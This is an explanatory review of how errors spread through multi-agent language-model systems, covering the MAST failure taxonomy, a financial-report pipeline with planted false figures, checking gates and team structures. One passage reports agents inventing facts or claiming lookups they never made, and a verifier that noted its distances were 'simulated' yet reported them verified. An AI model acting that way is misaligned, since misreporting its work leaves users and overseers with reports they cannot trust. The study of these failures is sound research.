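# Reliability of multi-agent language-model systems: how errors spread, and why telling agents to doubt their inputs often fails

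## How chained language-model agents work, and why small errors add up

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, usually with tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and acts on its own intermediate results. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and pass messages or results to one another. Developers build these systems to write software, answer research questions and draft documents. They hope that agents with separate roles will divide the work sensibly and catch each other's mistakes.

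In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that multi-agent systems often beat single agents only narrowly on popular benchmarks. Chaining is part of the problem, because one agent's early error can pass into every later step as other agents accept it and build on it. This is called error propagation. The obvious remedy is to tell agents to distrust their inputs, but they may then reject correct work.

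### Four agents and one report

Suppose a city council asks for a short report on how much fuel it would save by replacing its oldest diesel buses. One agent, the researcher, collects figures on the fleet from the transport department's web pages. The analyst uses those figures to calculate the saving. The writer turns the calculation into prose, and the reviewer approves the draft or sends it back. All four may be the same underlying model with different instructions.

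In this arrangement, called a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before it. The researcher is upstream of the analyst, and the writer is downstream. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The sending agent usually passes on a piece of text much shorter than everything it had to work with. Here the analyst receives a table of figures, but not the footnote on the web page they came from, unless someone designed the system to pass the page along too.

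Many systems use an orchestrator rather than a line of agents. The orchestrator is an agent that plans the work, decides which agent acts next, sends out subtasks and collects the results. In Magentic-One, for example, it directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. An orchestrator adds a handoff at the start, when it passes on the task, and errors can occur there. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In ten of them, all from a system called CaptainAgent, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question.

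Uncertainty can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks in company systems, used a language-model agent to audit 100 recorded runs from seven frameworks (software kits for building teams of agents). The auditor reported a problem in 29 runs. Across frameworks, handoffs repeatedly left out an upstream error or uncertainty, and the downstream agent treated the claim as an established fact or as independent confirmation. In the bus report, "about 40,000, possibly for the whole depot" becomes "40,000". Because the auditor was a language model, the 29 is best read as a count of the runs it flagged, not as a failure rate.

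### Slips, wrong assumptions and ways of catching them

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). For example, an analyst who has the right figures and formula but leaves one month out of the sum has made an execution error.

An upstream assumption error occurs when a false belief about the task, the plan or the data enters early and later agents build on it without checking. Suppose the transport department lists fuel in US gallons and the researcher labels the column "litres". Even if the analyst's arithmetic is correct and the writer reports the result accurately, the estimated saving will be too low by a factor of nearly four.

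These two mistakes call for different checks. A reviewer who redoes the addition will find the missing month but not the gallons error, because the gallons draft is internally consistent. Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its answer with no new information from outside. An outside check brings in evidence the model did not produce, such as a source document, a test that runs the code, a tool result, or an answer from someone who knows the fleet. The outside check for the gallons error is easy, since an agent only has to open the page and read the column heading, but it needs a reason to do so.

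Reliability also depends on whether the model is a reasoning model, trained to write out extended working before it answers, or a non-reasoning model, which answers directly or with brief working. Reasoning models do much better on long mechanical tasks. Sinha and colleagues tested models on looking up and adding numbers, and found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage more than a handful of steps in one go, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Longer working plausibly catches the dropped month. It does not catch the gallons error unless the input itself contains a sign of it, for instance that the fleet seems to run on a quarter of the fuel it should need.

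### The arithmetic of compounding

Let *p* be the probability that a single step goes right, and suppose the job takes *n* steps. If the steps are independent and nobody repairs a mistake, the job succeeds only when every step does:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

At 0.95 per step, ten steps all come out right about 60% of the time, and twenty steps about 36%. To find the length of task that a system can complete at a required success rate *s*, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and so

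n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 20 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | about 14 steps | about 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | about 69 steps | about 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | about 693 steps | about 105 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the length about ten times greater. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% increases the 50% length from about 69 steps to 693, even though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single questions.

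People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Yann LeCun, in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", used similar assumptions to argue that errors must overwhelm long outputs. Sinha and colleagues argue that if small gains in accuracy produce large gains in length, then short tests understate progress. Both conclusions are consistent with the formula. Which one matters in practice depends a good deal on the success rate the user needs, and the right-hand column of the table is much less encouraging than the one beside it.

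*n* is the number of steps, not the number of agents. If each of the four agents in the bus report takes ten steps, and each step has a 0.99 chance of being right, the report is right 0.99⁴⁰ of the time, or about two times in three.

The model assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at the same rate at every step, and that none are ever repaired. Sinha and colleagues use it as an illustration, then show that the error rate is not constant. They gave language models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a set, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate, that decline would require an accuracy of about 95.5%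 on every turn, which is inconsistent with the near-perfect first turn. Accuracy per turn falls over the course of a run, partly because models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones.

Errors at different steps are also probably not independent, and it is not obvious whether this makes a chain more or less reliable. If some tasks cause errors in every agent that runs on the same model, failures are concentrated in fewer runs, and more runs finish without error than pⁿ predicts. In the extreme case, where one task in twenty causes an error at every step and the rest cause none, success stays at 95% however long the chain is. But shared weaknesses also make review less effective, because a reviewer with the same blind spot as the researcher will miss the errors it was meant to catch.

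Repairing errors at each step can make the system more reliable. If a checker fixes half of all errors at each step and never changes correct work, an error rate of 5% falls to 2.5%, and the chance of completing twenty steps without an error rises from 36% to about 60%. Real checkers also flag and change some correct work, which can cancel the gain.

The formula also fits the gallons error poorly in a less obvious way. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of updates that are correct, regardless of whether the state before each update was correct. By that measure, the bus pipeline made one mistake at the start and none afterward, so its average step accuracy would be high. The formula is therefore a reasonable baseline for slips but a poor guide to upstream assumption errors. For those errors, reliability depends on how often the early belief is false and whether anything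 later would expose it.

### Fourteen ways to fail: the MAST study

Cemri and colleagues read logs on a large scale to learn what goes wrong in practice, and produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has become the usual reference point in the field. Their data set contains 1,642 traces, each the full record of one run, from seven frameworks: AG2, MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Most of the tasks involve programming, mathematics or general question answering.

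The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the groups to places where a system could include a check: the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for calling the job done.

| Group | Failure modes | What it might look like in the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The researcher collects figures for trams, or runs the same search twenty times |
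| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning | The analyst receives a column with no unit and guesses instead of asking |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | The reviewer approves the draft after checking its grammar |

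Expert annotators developed the categories by closely reading 150 traces, then tested how consistently they applied them, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement and 0 being chance level.) Labelling all 1,642 traces by hand was impractical, so OpenAI's reasoning model o1 labelled them using the experts' definitions. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77, which is respectable, but the counts for the full set are based on o1's judgments and reflect any biases it has.

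MAST has no separate category for upstream assumption errors. They tend to be classified as verification failures, because verification is the last point at which the chain could have caught them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline whose later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the upstream evidence had any substance. It classifies this case as inadequate output checking. MAST also has gaps of another kind. It is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures with no MAST counterpart that appear only when each agent keeps a private state.

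The most quoted claim in the MAST paper is a conjecture that better base models won't be enough to remove these failures. Cemri and colleagues argue by analogy with human organisations, which can fail even with capable people if they are badly organised. They also tried rewriting the agents' roles and rearranging the team while keeping the model fixed. Success rates rose, which shows that design matters, but many failures remained. Because the model stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show that these failures would persist with a better one.

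The traces also cannot establish whether the conjecture holds for newer models. They come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, and the newest of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Some MAST modes, such as repeating steps or losing track of the conversation, seem likely to be less common in stronger models. The conjecture seems much more likely to hold for failures such as a missing unit that no agent has the means to look up.

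### Where the error entered

A label such as "incorrect verification" identifies where a failure became visible, but an engineer who wants to fix the system needs to know where the error entered. Wang and colleagues took 95 failed runs from public records, most of them from a collection called Who&When, and traced each to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

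They then applied MAST labels to the same runs, and "incorrect verification" fitted 44 of them. The underlying errors in those 44 runs were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications (an agent invented a fact or claimed a lookup it never made), six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective briefs. A reviewer would have had to ask for sources to stop the fabrications, but check the user's original request to stop the corrupted handoffs.

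In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 41 of those 68, the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For example, one verifier wrote that the distances it had been given were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These results depend on annotations by a language model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues report no human agreement figures for them. As a partial check, they compared the error origins Claude identified with the "decisive step" that human labellers had marked in the Who&When runs. The two were within one step in 59% of cases. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude's origin was earlier, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption behind the decisive step.

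### Failed repair in group discussion

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors stay where they are, but multi-agent debates are designed to shift them. In these debates, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and explanations, and revise their own, typically for up to five rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in such debates. The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 runs on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that went beyond one round.

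The taxonomy sorts failures into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A run can fall into several categories. Recovery failures, in which the group has a correction or a better answer available but does not adopt it, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked, appeared in 83.4%. Language models did most of the sorting here too. As a check, three human annotators read each of 200 sampled debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

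The 94.9% is less surprising than it sounds, because a debate that ends on the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover from something. The comparison with successful debates is more informative. Pitre and colleagues had a model list the errors in 500 debates that ended correctly, without telling it the outcome, and 91.2% contained at least one. Cemri and colleagues had likewise found MAST failure modes in runs that succeeded. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but a wrong framing survived correction in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, and premature consensus occurred in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. The prompt for the failed debates presupposed a failure, so the labels are not strictly comparable, and Pitre and colleagues emphasize only the large gaps.

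If most successful runs contain errors, the assumption that errors are never repaired is wrong for debates, and success depends largely on whether the agents repair them. Access to evidence helped most in these experiments. Giving the agents retrieval (a way to fetch relevant text) cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate.

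It is unclear whether this applies to pipelines. Pitre and colleagues studied discussion, not work that passes through files and tools, and they say such settings may fail in other ways. In a debate, every agent gets another look at the question after seeing the others' answers. In the bus report, the writer gets the analyst's number once, and no agent checks the page that lists the gallons again unless the reviewer sends the draft back.

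## A wrong figure passed through a four-agent financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline for financial reports much like the one behind the bus report. They altered some of the figures right after the first agent wrote them, then measured how many of the false figures a checker could still find at each later stage. The title's "hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as fact, though here the experimenters planted them. A workshop at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper.

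### The pipeline and the planted errors

The researcher agent extracts exact figures from a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The analyst computes year-on-year changes and ratios from the researcher's text. The writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. After the first stage, each agent receives only its predecessor's text, so it gets each figure without a page reference or any indication of how certain the figure is.

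The questions come from *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), a test set of 10,231 questions about publicly traded companies, with answers and supporting evidence. A sample of 150 is openly available. Singh and Pawar dropped ten of these that led to answers without usable numbers, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the other 140 as multi-part assignments, closer to what an analyst might receive at work.

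A script then altered two or three figures in each researcher's text, 346 in all. Of these, 270 were dollar amounts, 49 were percentages and 27 were other large numbers. The script moved amounts up or down by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. It logged every change, so the experimenters knew which figures were false.

### From a cost figure to an approved sentence

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing. The researcher's text gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst reports an 8.3% increase on the previous year. The writer describes "significant cost headwinds", with costs rising 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves this as well-structured analysis with sound reasoning.

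The claim gets harder to check as it passes from agent to agent. Checking the raw figure takes one lookup, while checking the growth rate takes two lookups and a division. The remark about supply chains adds a cause, and a reader who doubts the cause has no particular reason to suspect the underlying number. By the end, the cost, the growth rate and the explanation are consistent with one another, and the reviewer can test only for that consistency.

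The arithmetic in the example does not match Boeing's accounts. Boeing (2023) reported total costs of $63,106 million for 2022 and $59,269 million for 2021, a rise of about 6.5%. An analyst using the false figure for 2022 and the correct one for 2021 would calculate a rise of about 20%. The false figure is only 12.8% above the true one, although the script changed amounts by at least 15%. The example therefore looks like an illustration rather than a logged case.

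A calculation can hide an error or expose it, depending on what else is in the text. Here, correct calculations from the wrong figure would have made the error easier to notice. Boeing's revenue rose by 7% that year, to $66.6 billion, so a reviewer who saw the figures side by side would have had reason to question a 20% rise in costs, to $71.2 billion, which is more than the company's revenue.

### How much a checker finds at each stage

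In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and Singh and Pawar applied two detectors to each agent's text. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, which was told to act as a forensic financial auditor and flag suspicious claims but had no access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with a reference and allowed a difference of up to 1%. The reference contained FinanceBench's answers and evidence, and the researcher's text from before the alteration.

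| Text checked | Model judge | Number matcher | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both detectors, more than half of the decline happens at the first handoff, where raw figures become calculations. The reviewer makes little difference in either direction. Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text. Singh and Pawar slightly overstate their result when they say that every error was detectable at the first stage. Together, the detectors found 97.7% of the errors there and missed eight, each of which at least one detector found at a later stage.

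The number matcher's decline is the more surprising of the two, because the matcher had the right answers throughout. But it can only compare one number with another. It can check $71.2 billion against $63.1 billion, but a growth rate that an agent has just computed may have no counterpart in the reference. A person with the filing could redo the calculation. Singh and Pawar argue that the transformations destroy the information needed to verify the original claim, but the matcher's results don't support so strong a claim. In their Boeing example, the approved sentence still contains the false $71.2 billion, which anyone can refute by checking the filing.

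Part of the decline may come from figures that dropped out of the text. The detection rates are shares of all 346 errors, whether or not a later agent kept the figure. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the planted figures remained in the final text, even without any checking. The paper does not report how many of the 82 undetected errors were still in the text. Dropping a wrong figure does not always remove the error, because a growth rate computed from it can remain.

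### Models told to be sceptical

To test whether a better model would catch more errors, Singh and Pawar had four other models act as the sceptic and check the researcher's text, where the figures are still in raw form. Llama 3 70B detected 51.4% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. GPT-4o's 72.0% from the first experiment is statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini and DeepSeek results.

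The models caught altered percentages much more often than altered dollar amounts (71–98% versus 49–86%, depending on the model). A jump in a supermarket chain's profit margin from 3% to 14% looks wrong to anyone who knows the trade, but a manufacturer of Boeing's size could easily have costs of $63 billion or $71 billion. A reader without the filing can check whether an amount is the right order of magnitude and agrees with the other figures in the text. If it passes both checks, the reader can't work out the true value by thinking further and needs the filing.

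Part of Qwen's lead could come from recall, because SEC filings are public and a large model may have learned some of them in training. Recall would not help with a company's private accounts.

Singh and Pawar call the limit a structural ceiling and project that Qwen's detection rate would fall from 87.0% to 60–65% by the final text. They did not run Qwen on the later stages, so the projection assumes that its rate would decline roughly as GPT-4o's did. That may be right, but a model that is better at spotting bad figures might also be better at working backwards from a growth rate.

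A more serious gap is that Singh and Pawar don't report the sceptical models' false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct figures that a check wrongly flags. A model that flagged every number in the text would score 100% on this test. Suppose the researcher's text holds 20 figures, three of them false. A sceptic that catches 87% of the false figures and wrongly flags 30% of the correct ones would raise seven or eight alarms per report, about five of them mistaken. One that wrongly flags 2% would raise a mistaken alarm only about once in three reports. The published results are compatible with either rate, and the difference matters a great deal once other agents act on the alarms.

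### Gates at the handoffs

Singh and Pawar's remedy is a gate that checks one agent's output before the next agent receives it. The gates compare figures with reference values and don't use a language model. They allow a difference of 2%, so rounding $71.2 billion to $71 billion doesn't trigger one. When a figure differs by more than that, the gate marks it as refuted and instructs the next agent to use the corrected figure. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds per run.

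All the agents in this experiment ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pipeline was tested in three versions. The first had no checks. The second ran the same matcher only after the last agent, where it could detect errors but not correct them. The third had a gate at every handoff.

| | No check | Final check only | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures still in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
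| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced with the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The first gate detected 75.4% of the 346 errors. Adding the other two gates raised the total to 76.9%, or five more errors.

Detecting an error was easier than repairing it. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the correct one. Singh and Pawar blame these omissions for the fall in quality from 4.44 to 3.93. The evaluator scored internal consistency and had no access to the true figures, so a fluent report with a false number could outscore an accurate report with a number missing. Singh and Pawar expect that inserting the correct value into the next agent's input would recover much of the lost quality.

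Their explanation is plausible, but the size of the fall in quality is uncertain. The two versions without gates differ by 0.28 points, presumably because of chance variation between runs, since the final check in one of them cannot alter the report. The gated reports score only 0.23 points below the version with no checks, which is smaller than that difference. The 54.0% correction rate also overstates the gates' effect, because the correct value appeared in about 26% of cases without any correction mechanism. The gates therefore account for roughly half of that rate.

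Agents also struggle to repair errors in other kinds of work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines agents that complete tasks through a computer's command line and check their own results. Across ten models, the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Models that repaired more of these errors also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98.

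Singh and Pawar also checked the gates for false alarms. In one of 266 interventions (0.4%), the gate had refuted a correct value. But the gates also caught exactly 266 planted errors. If the audit covered only those cases, the 0.4% rate does not measure how often the gates flagged correct figures elsewhere in the reports.

The gates cannot catch errors within the tolerance. If the researcher had written $64.2 billion for Boeing's costs, an error of more than a billion dollars would have passed. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test alterations below 5%, which may be more common than large ones in some fields.

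### Multiplying the escape rates

To predict how many errors get through a gated pipeline of any length, Singh and Pawar define an escape probability for each handoff, equal to one minus the gate's detection rate. They treat the pipeline as a Markov process, a sequence of states in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and "invisible". The probability of surviving all three gates is then the product of the escape probabilities:

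P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2%, about 1.5 times the predicted 10.6%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to gates that miss a figure because an agent has rounded it, reformatted it or converted its units. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the detection rates they used to derive the escape probabilities already reflect such misses.

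The multiplication is the more likely source of the problem. It is valid only if 0.483 is the chance that the second gate misses an error the first gate has already missed. The published confidence intervals fit a different reading, in which each gate's rate is a share of all 346 errors. On that reading, most of the errors the second gate caught had already been flagged by the first gate and left in the text by the analyst. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the later gates caught only five of them. So 80 errors, or 23.1%, passed every gate, more than twice the share the formula gives. Less than 23.1% of the errors remained in the final text because some of the uncaught figures were dropped anyway.

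It makes sense that the gates fail in the same cases. A matcher that cannot recognise "71200" (in millions) and "$71.2B" as the same amount will probably fail at every handoff where both forms appear.

The 89.3% for the last handoff needs the same correction, because only 24.6% of the planted figures, about 85, were left in the writer's text when the third gate ran. The gate flagged 37. If all 37 were among those 85, it caught about 44% of them, whereas Singh and Pawar take the 89.3% to mean that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are embedded in prose. In the first experiment, where no gate had cleaned the text beforehand, a similar matcher found 65.0% of all the planted errors in the writer's output.

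Singh and Pawar extend the formula to a gated pipeline of six agents and predict that roughly 8–12% of errors will survive, down from the 16.2% they measured with four. The formula assumes that each additional gate removes a further share of the remaining errors, but the five new catches out of 85 suggest that more gates of the same kind would add very little.

### Early checks against late checks

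The paper's main conclusion is that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Survival was 16.2% with the gates and 58.4% with the final check, but this comparison is less informative than it looks, because the gates could get errors corrected while the final check could only detect them. Survival counts the errors left in the text, so the final check was bound to score about the same as no check. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the analyst or the writer with the same notes that the gates attach.

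The first experiment gives some idea of how that test might turn out. The number matcher found 91.9% of the errors in the researcher's text and 67.1% in the final text. A late check that could correct errors would probably do worse than an early one, but probably by well under 42 percentage points.

The experiment also favours the first gate because the script planted every error immediately before it. In real use, an analyst can divide by the wrong year or a writer can invent a cause, and a gate before both steps can't catch either mistake. In the Who&When runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, which gives some independent support for putting a good check near the start but doesn't justify leaving the later handoffs unchecked.

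How much information each agent receives may matter as much as where the checks are. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which every agent saw the original question and all earlier outputs, not just the latest one. They split each response into single claims and scored them by comparison with reference facts and by a model's judgment. Over three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 (lower is better). Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents lost some correct content. The result shows that errors don't always grow as they move down a chain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra context, and the chains differed from the financial pipeline in models, tasks and scoring.

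Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they did not test handoffs that carry citations or labelled data fields, which might keep a figure attached to its source from the beginning. They also tested only a straight line of agents, and errors can spread differently in teams that branch. Several of their models are old by now (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024). Newer models may follow a gate's corrections more reliably and leave fewer holes, but they still won't be able to verify a plausible dollar amount they have never seen unless someone gives them the filing.

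### Gates without an answer key

The gates worked because they had trustworthy reference values to compare with. A company that commissions a new report usually doesn't have these values, since finding them is the researcher's job. The nearest practical substitute is to make the researcher show where each figure came from and have a program check the evidence.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 questions about 90 recent SEC filings. Ten models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card had to return each figure with its page and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number. It rejected many wrong answers, but between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000, depending on the model and the set-up, were wrong and passed every check.

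When the models answered directly, without retries or extended reasoning, 57% of these undetected errors involved the wrong scale or unit. Another 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. For example, one question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The model quoted the correct line but took −2,874 from it instead of 3,145. Both numbers appear in that line, and only the column headings show which one answers the question.

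Errors like these are harder for a matcher to catch than the ones Singh and Pawar planted, because a random shift of 15–40% usually produces a number that appears nowhere in the filing. If a researcher gave Boeing's 2021 costs as the figure for 2022, a gate that checked only whether the number was in the filing would let it through. Nandula suggests requiring the quotation to include the column heading and the statement of units, so that a program can check how they relate to the figure. That would also catch the gallons in the bus report.

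When an answer failed a check, Nandula told the model which one and let it try once more. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and it rose significantly for four models. A model that repeats a wrong value can pass the checker by finding a line that contains it.

In some workflows, the reference is instead a set of written rules, such as payout limits or authorised discounts. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) evaluated her own company's proprietary system, which checks handoffs against such rules, again without a language model. The system ran in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage, and stopped a run when it found a violation. Elina read all 94 stops by hand and classed 35 (37%) as false alarms. When she counted those stops as failed work, runs with the system scored below runs without it in four of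 the six workflows.

A leftover setting from earlier trials caused 22 of these stops. It triggered the strictest level of checking, which required a record of sources but did not recognise the records the agents had supplied. In eight cases, the system treated a valid empty answer, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as missing data. In four, agents had correctly refused an insurance claim, but the gate compared their payout of zero with the amount due on a valid claim. The first version of the paper counted many of these stops as successes because the scoring program for three of the workflows gave full marks for any early halt.

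## How the structure of a team changes the spread of an error

In the financial pipeline, each agent read only its predecessor's text, so a false figure could travel in only one direction. In a branching team, three researchers could collect the fuel figures for the bus report separately, or an orchestrator could hand out subtasks and compare the results. A team's structure determines which agents read an error and whether any of them can compare it with another version.

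### Five structures and six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five structures, keeping the prompts and tools the same and varying only the model and the connections between agents.

A single agent does all the work in one loop and can see everything it has done so far. In an independent team, three agents work without exchanging messages, and an aggregator joins their outputs. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents over up to five rounds and checks their results before combining them. In a decentralized team, the agents read each other's messages and debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other a limited number of messages.

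The aggregator in the independent team is not allowed to compare the outputs or take a vote. Kim and colleagues chose this rule to isolate the effect of working in parallel, but the rule makes the independent team a poor stand-in for systems that run several agents and keep the majority answer.

Each configuration in the study combines one model, one structure and one benchmark. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, in all five structures on four benchmarks, which makes 180 configurations. Many accounts still quote an earlier version of the paper that included only these. The current version adds two benchmarks with eight models each, for a total of 260 configurations, and some of the statistical results changed. For example, coordination overhead rose significantly with the number of tools a task involved on the original four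 benchmarks, but that result is no longer significant with all six.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Routine office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
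| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's performance. On financial analysis, performance rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 80.8%. On sequential planning, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%, a loss of 70.0%. Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

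Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to whether a task divides into parts. In a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stone on the grid, and then crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did any necessary work.

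This explanation has little to do with catching errors. On Finance Agent, independent teams gained 57% without any cross-checking, so most of the centralized team's advantage over a single agent probably came from covering more of the task. The comparison between centralized and independent teams is better evidence of an orchestrator's value. Centralized teams did better on five of the six benchmarks. The exception is Terminal-Bench, but the study used only 20 of its tasks, and the margin of error for each configuration is typically about 20 percentage points.

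It is also unclear whether compute was matched. Kim and colleagues say they gave every structure the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Yet on their measure of successes per thousand tokens, single agents score 67.7 and hybrid teams 13.6, even though both solved about 45% of the tasks. This implies that the hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens. If the teams did have more compute, a shortage of it can't explain their losses on planning.

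### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's most quoted figures are for trace-level error amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in each run's record. The value is 1.0 for a single agent by definition, 17.2 for independent teams, and 4.4 for centralized teams.

It is easy to read these numbers as saying that independent teams fail 17.2 times as often, but that is impossible. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%. The paper defines a separate task-level measure for failure rates:

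task-level amplification = failure rate of the team / failure rate of the single agent

Applying this formula to the published average success rates gives the last column below.

| Structure | Average turns per task | Trace-level amplification | Average success rate | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
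| Decentralized | 26.1 | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent teams therefore failed about 18% more often than single agents, and the other structures failed about as often as single agents. Kim and colleagues give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, a little higher than these averages suggest. The paper presents the averages as covering all six benchmarks, but they seem to come from the original four. The single agent's success rate is 46.6% over those four and 45.5% over all six.

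The trace-level measure is hard to interpret even by itself. Independent agents exchange no messages, the study found no coordination failures among them, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so it is unclear which failures could have created 17 times as much work.

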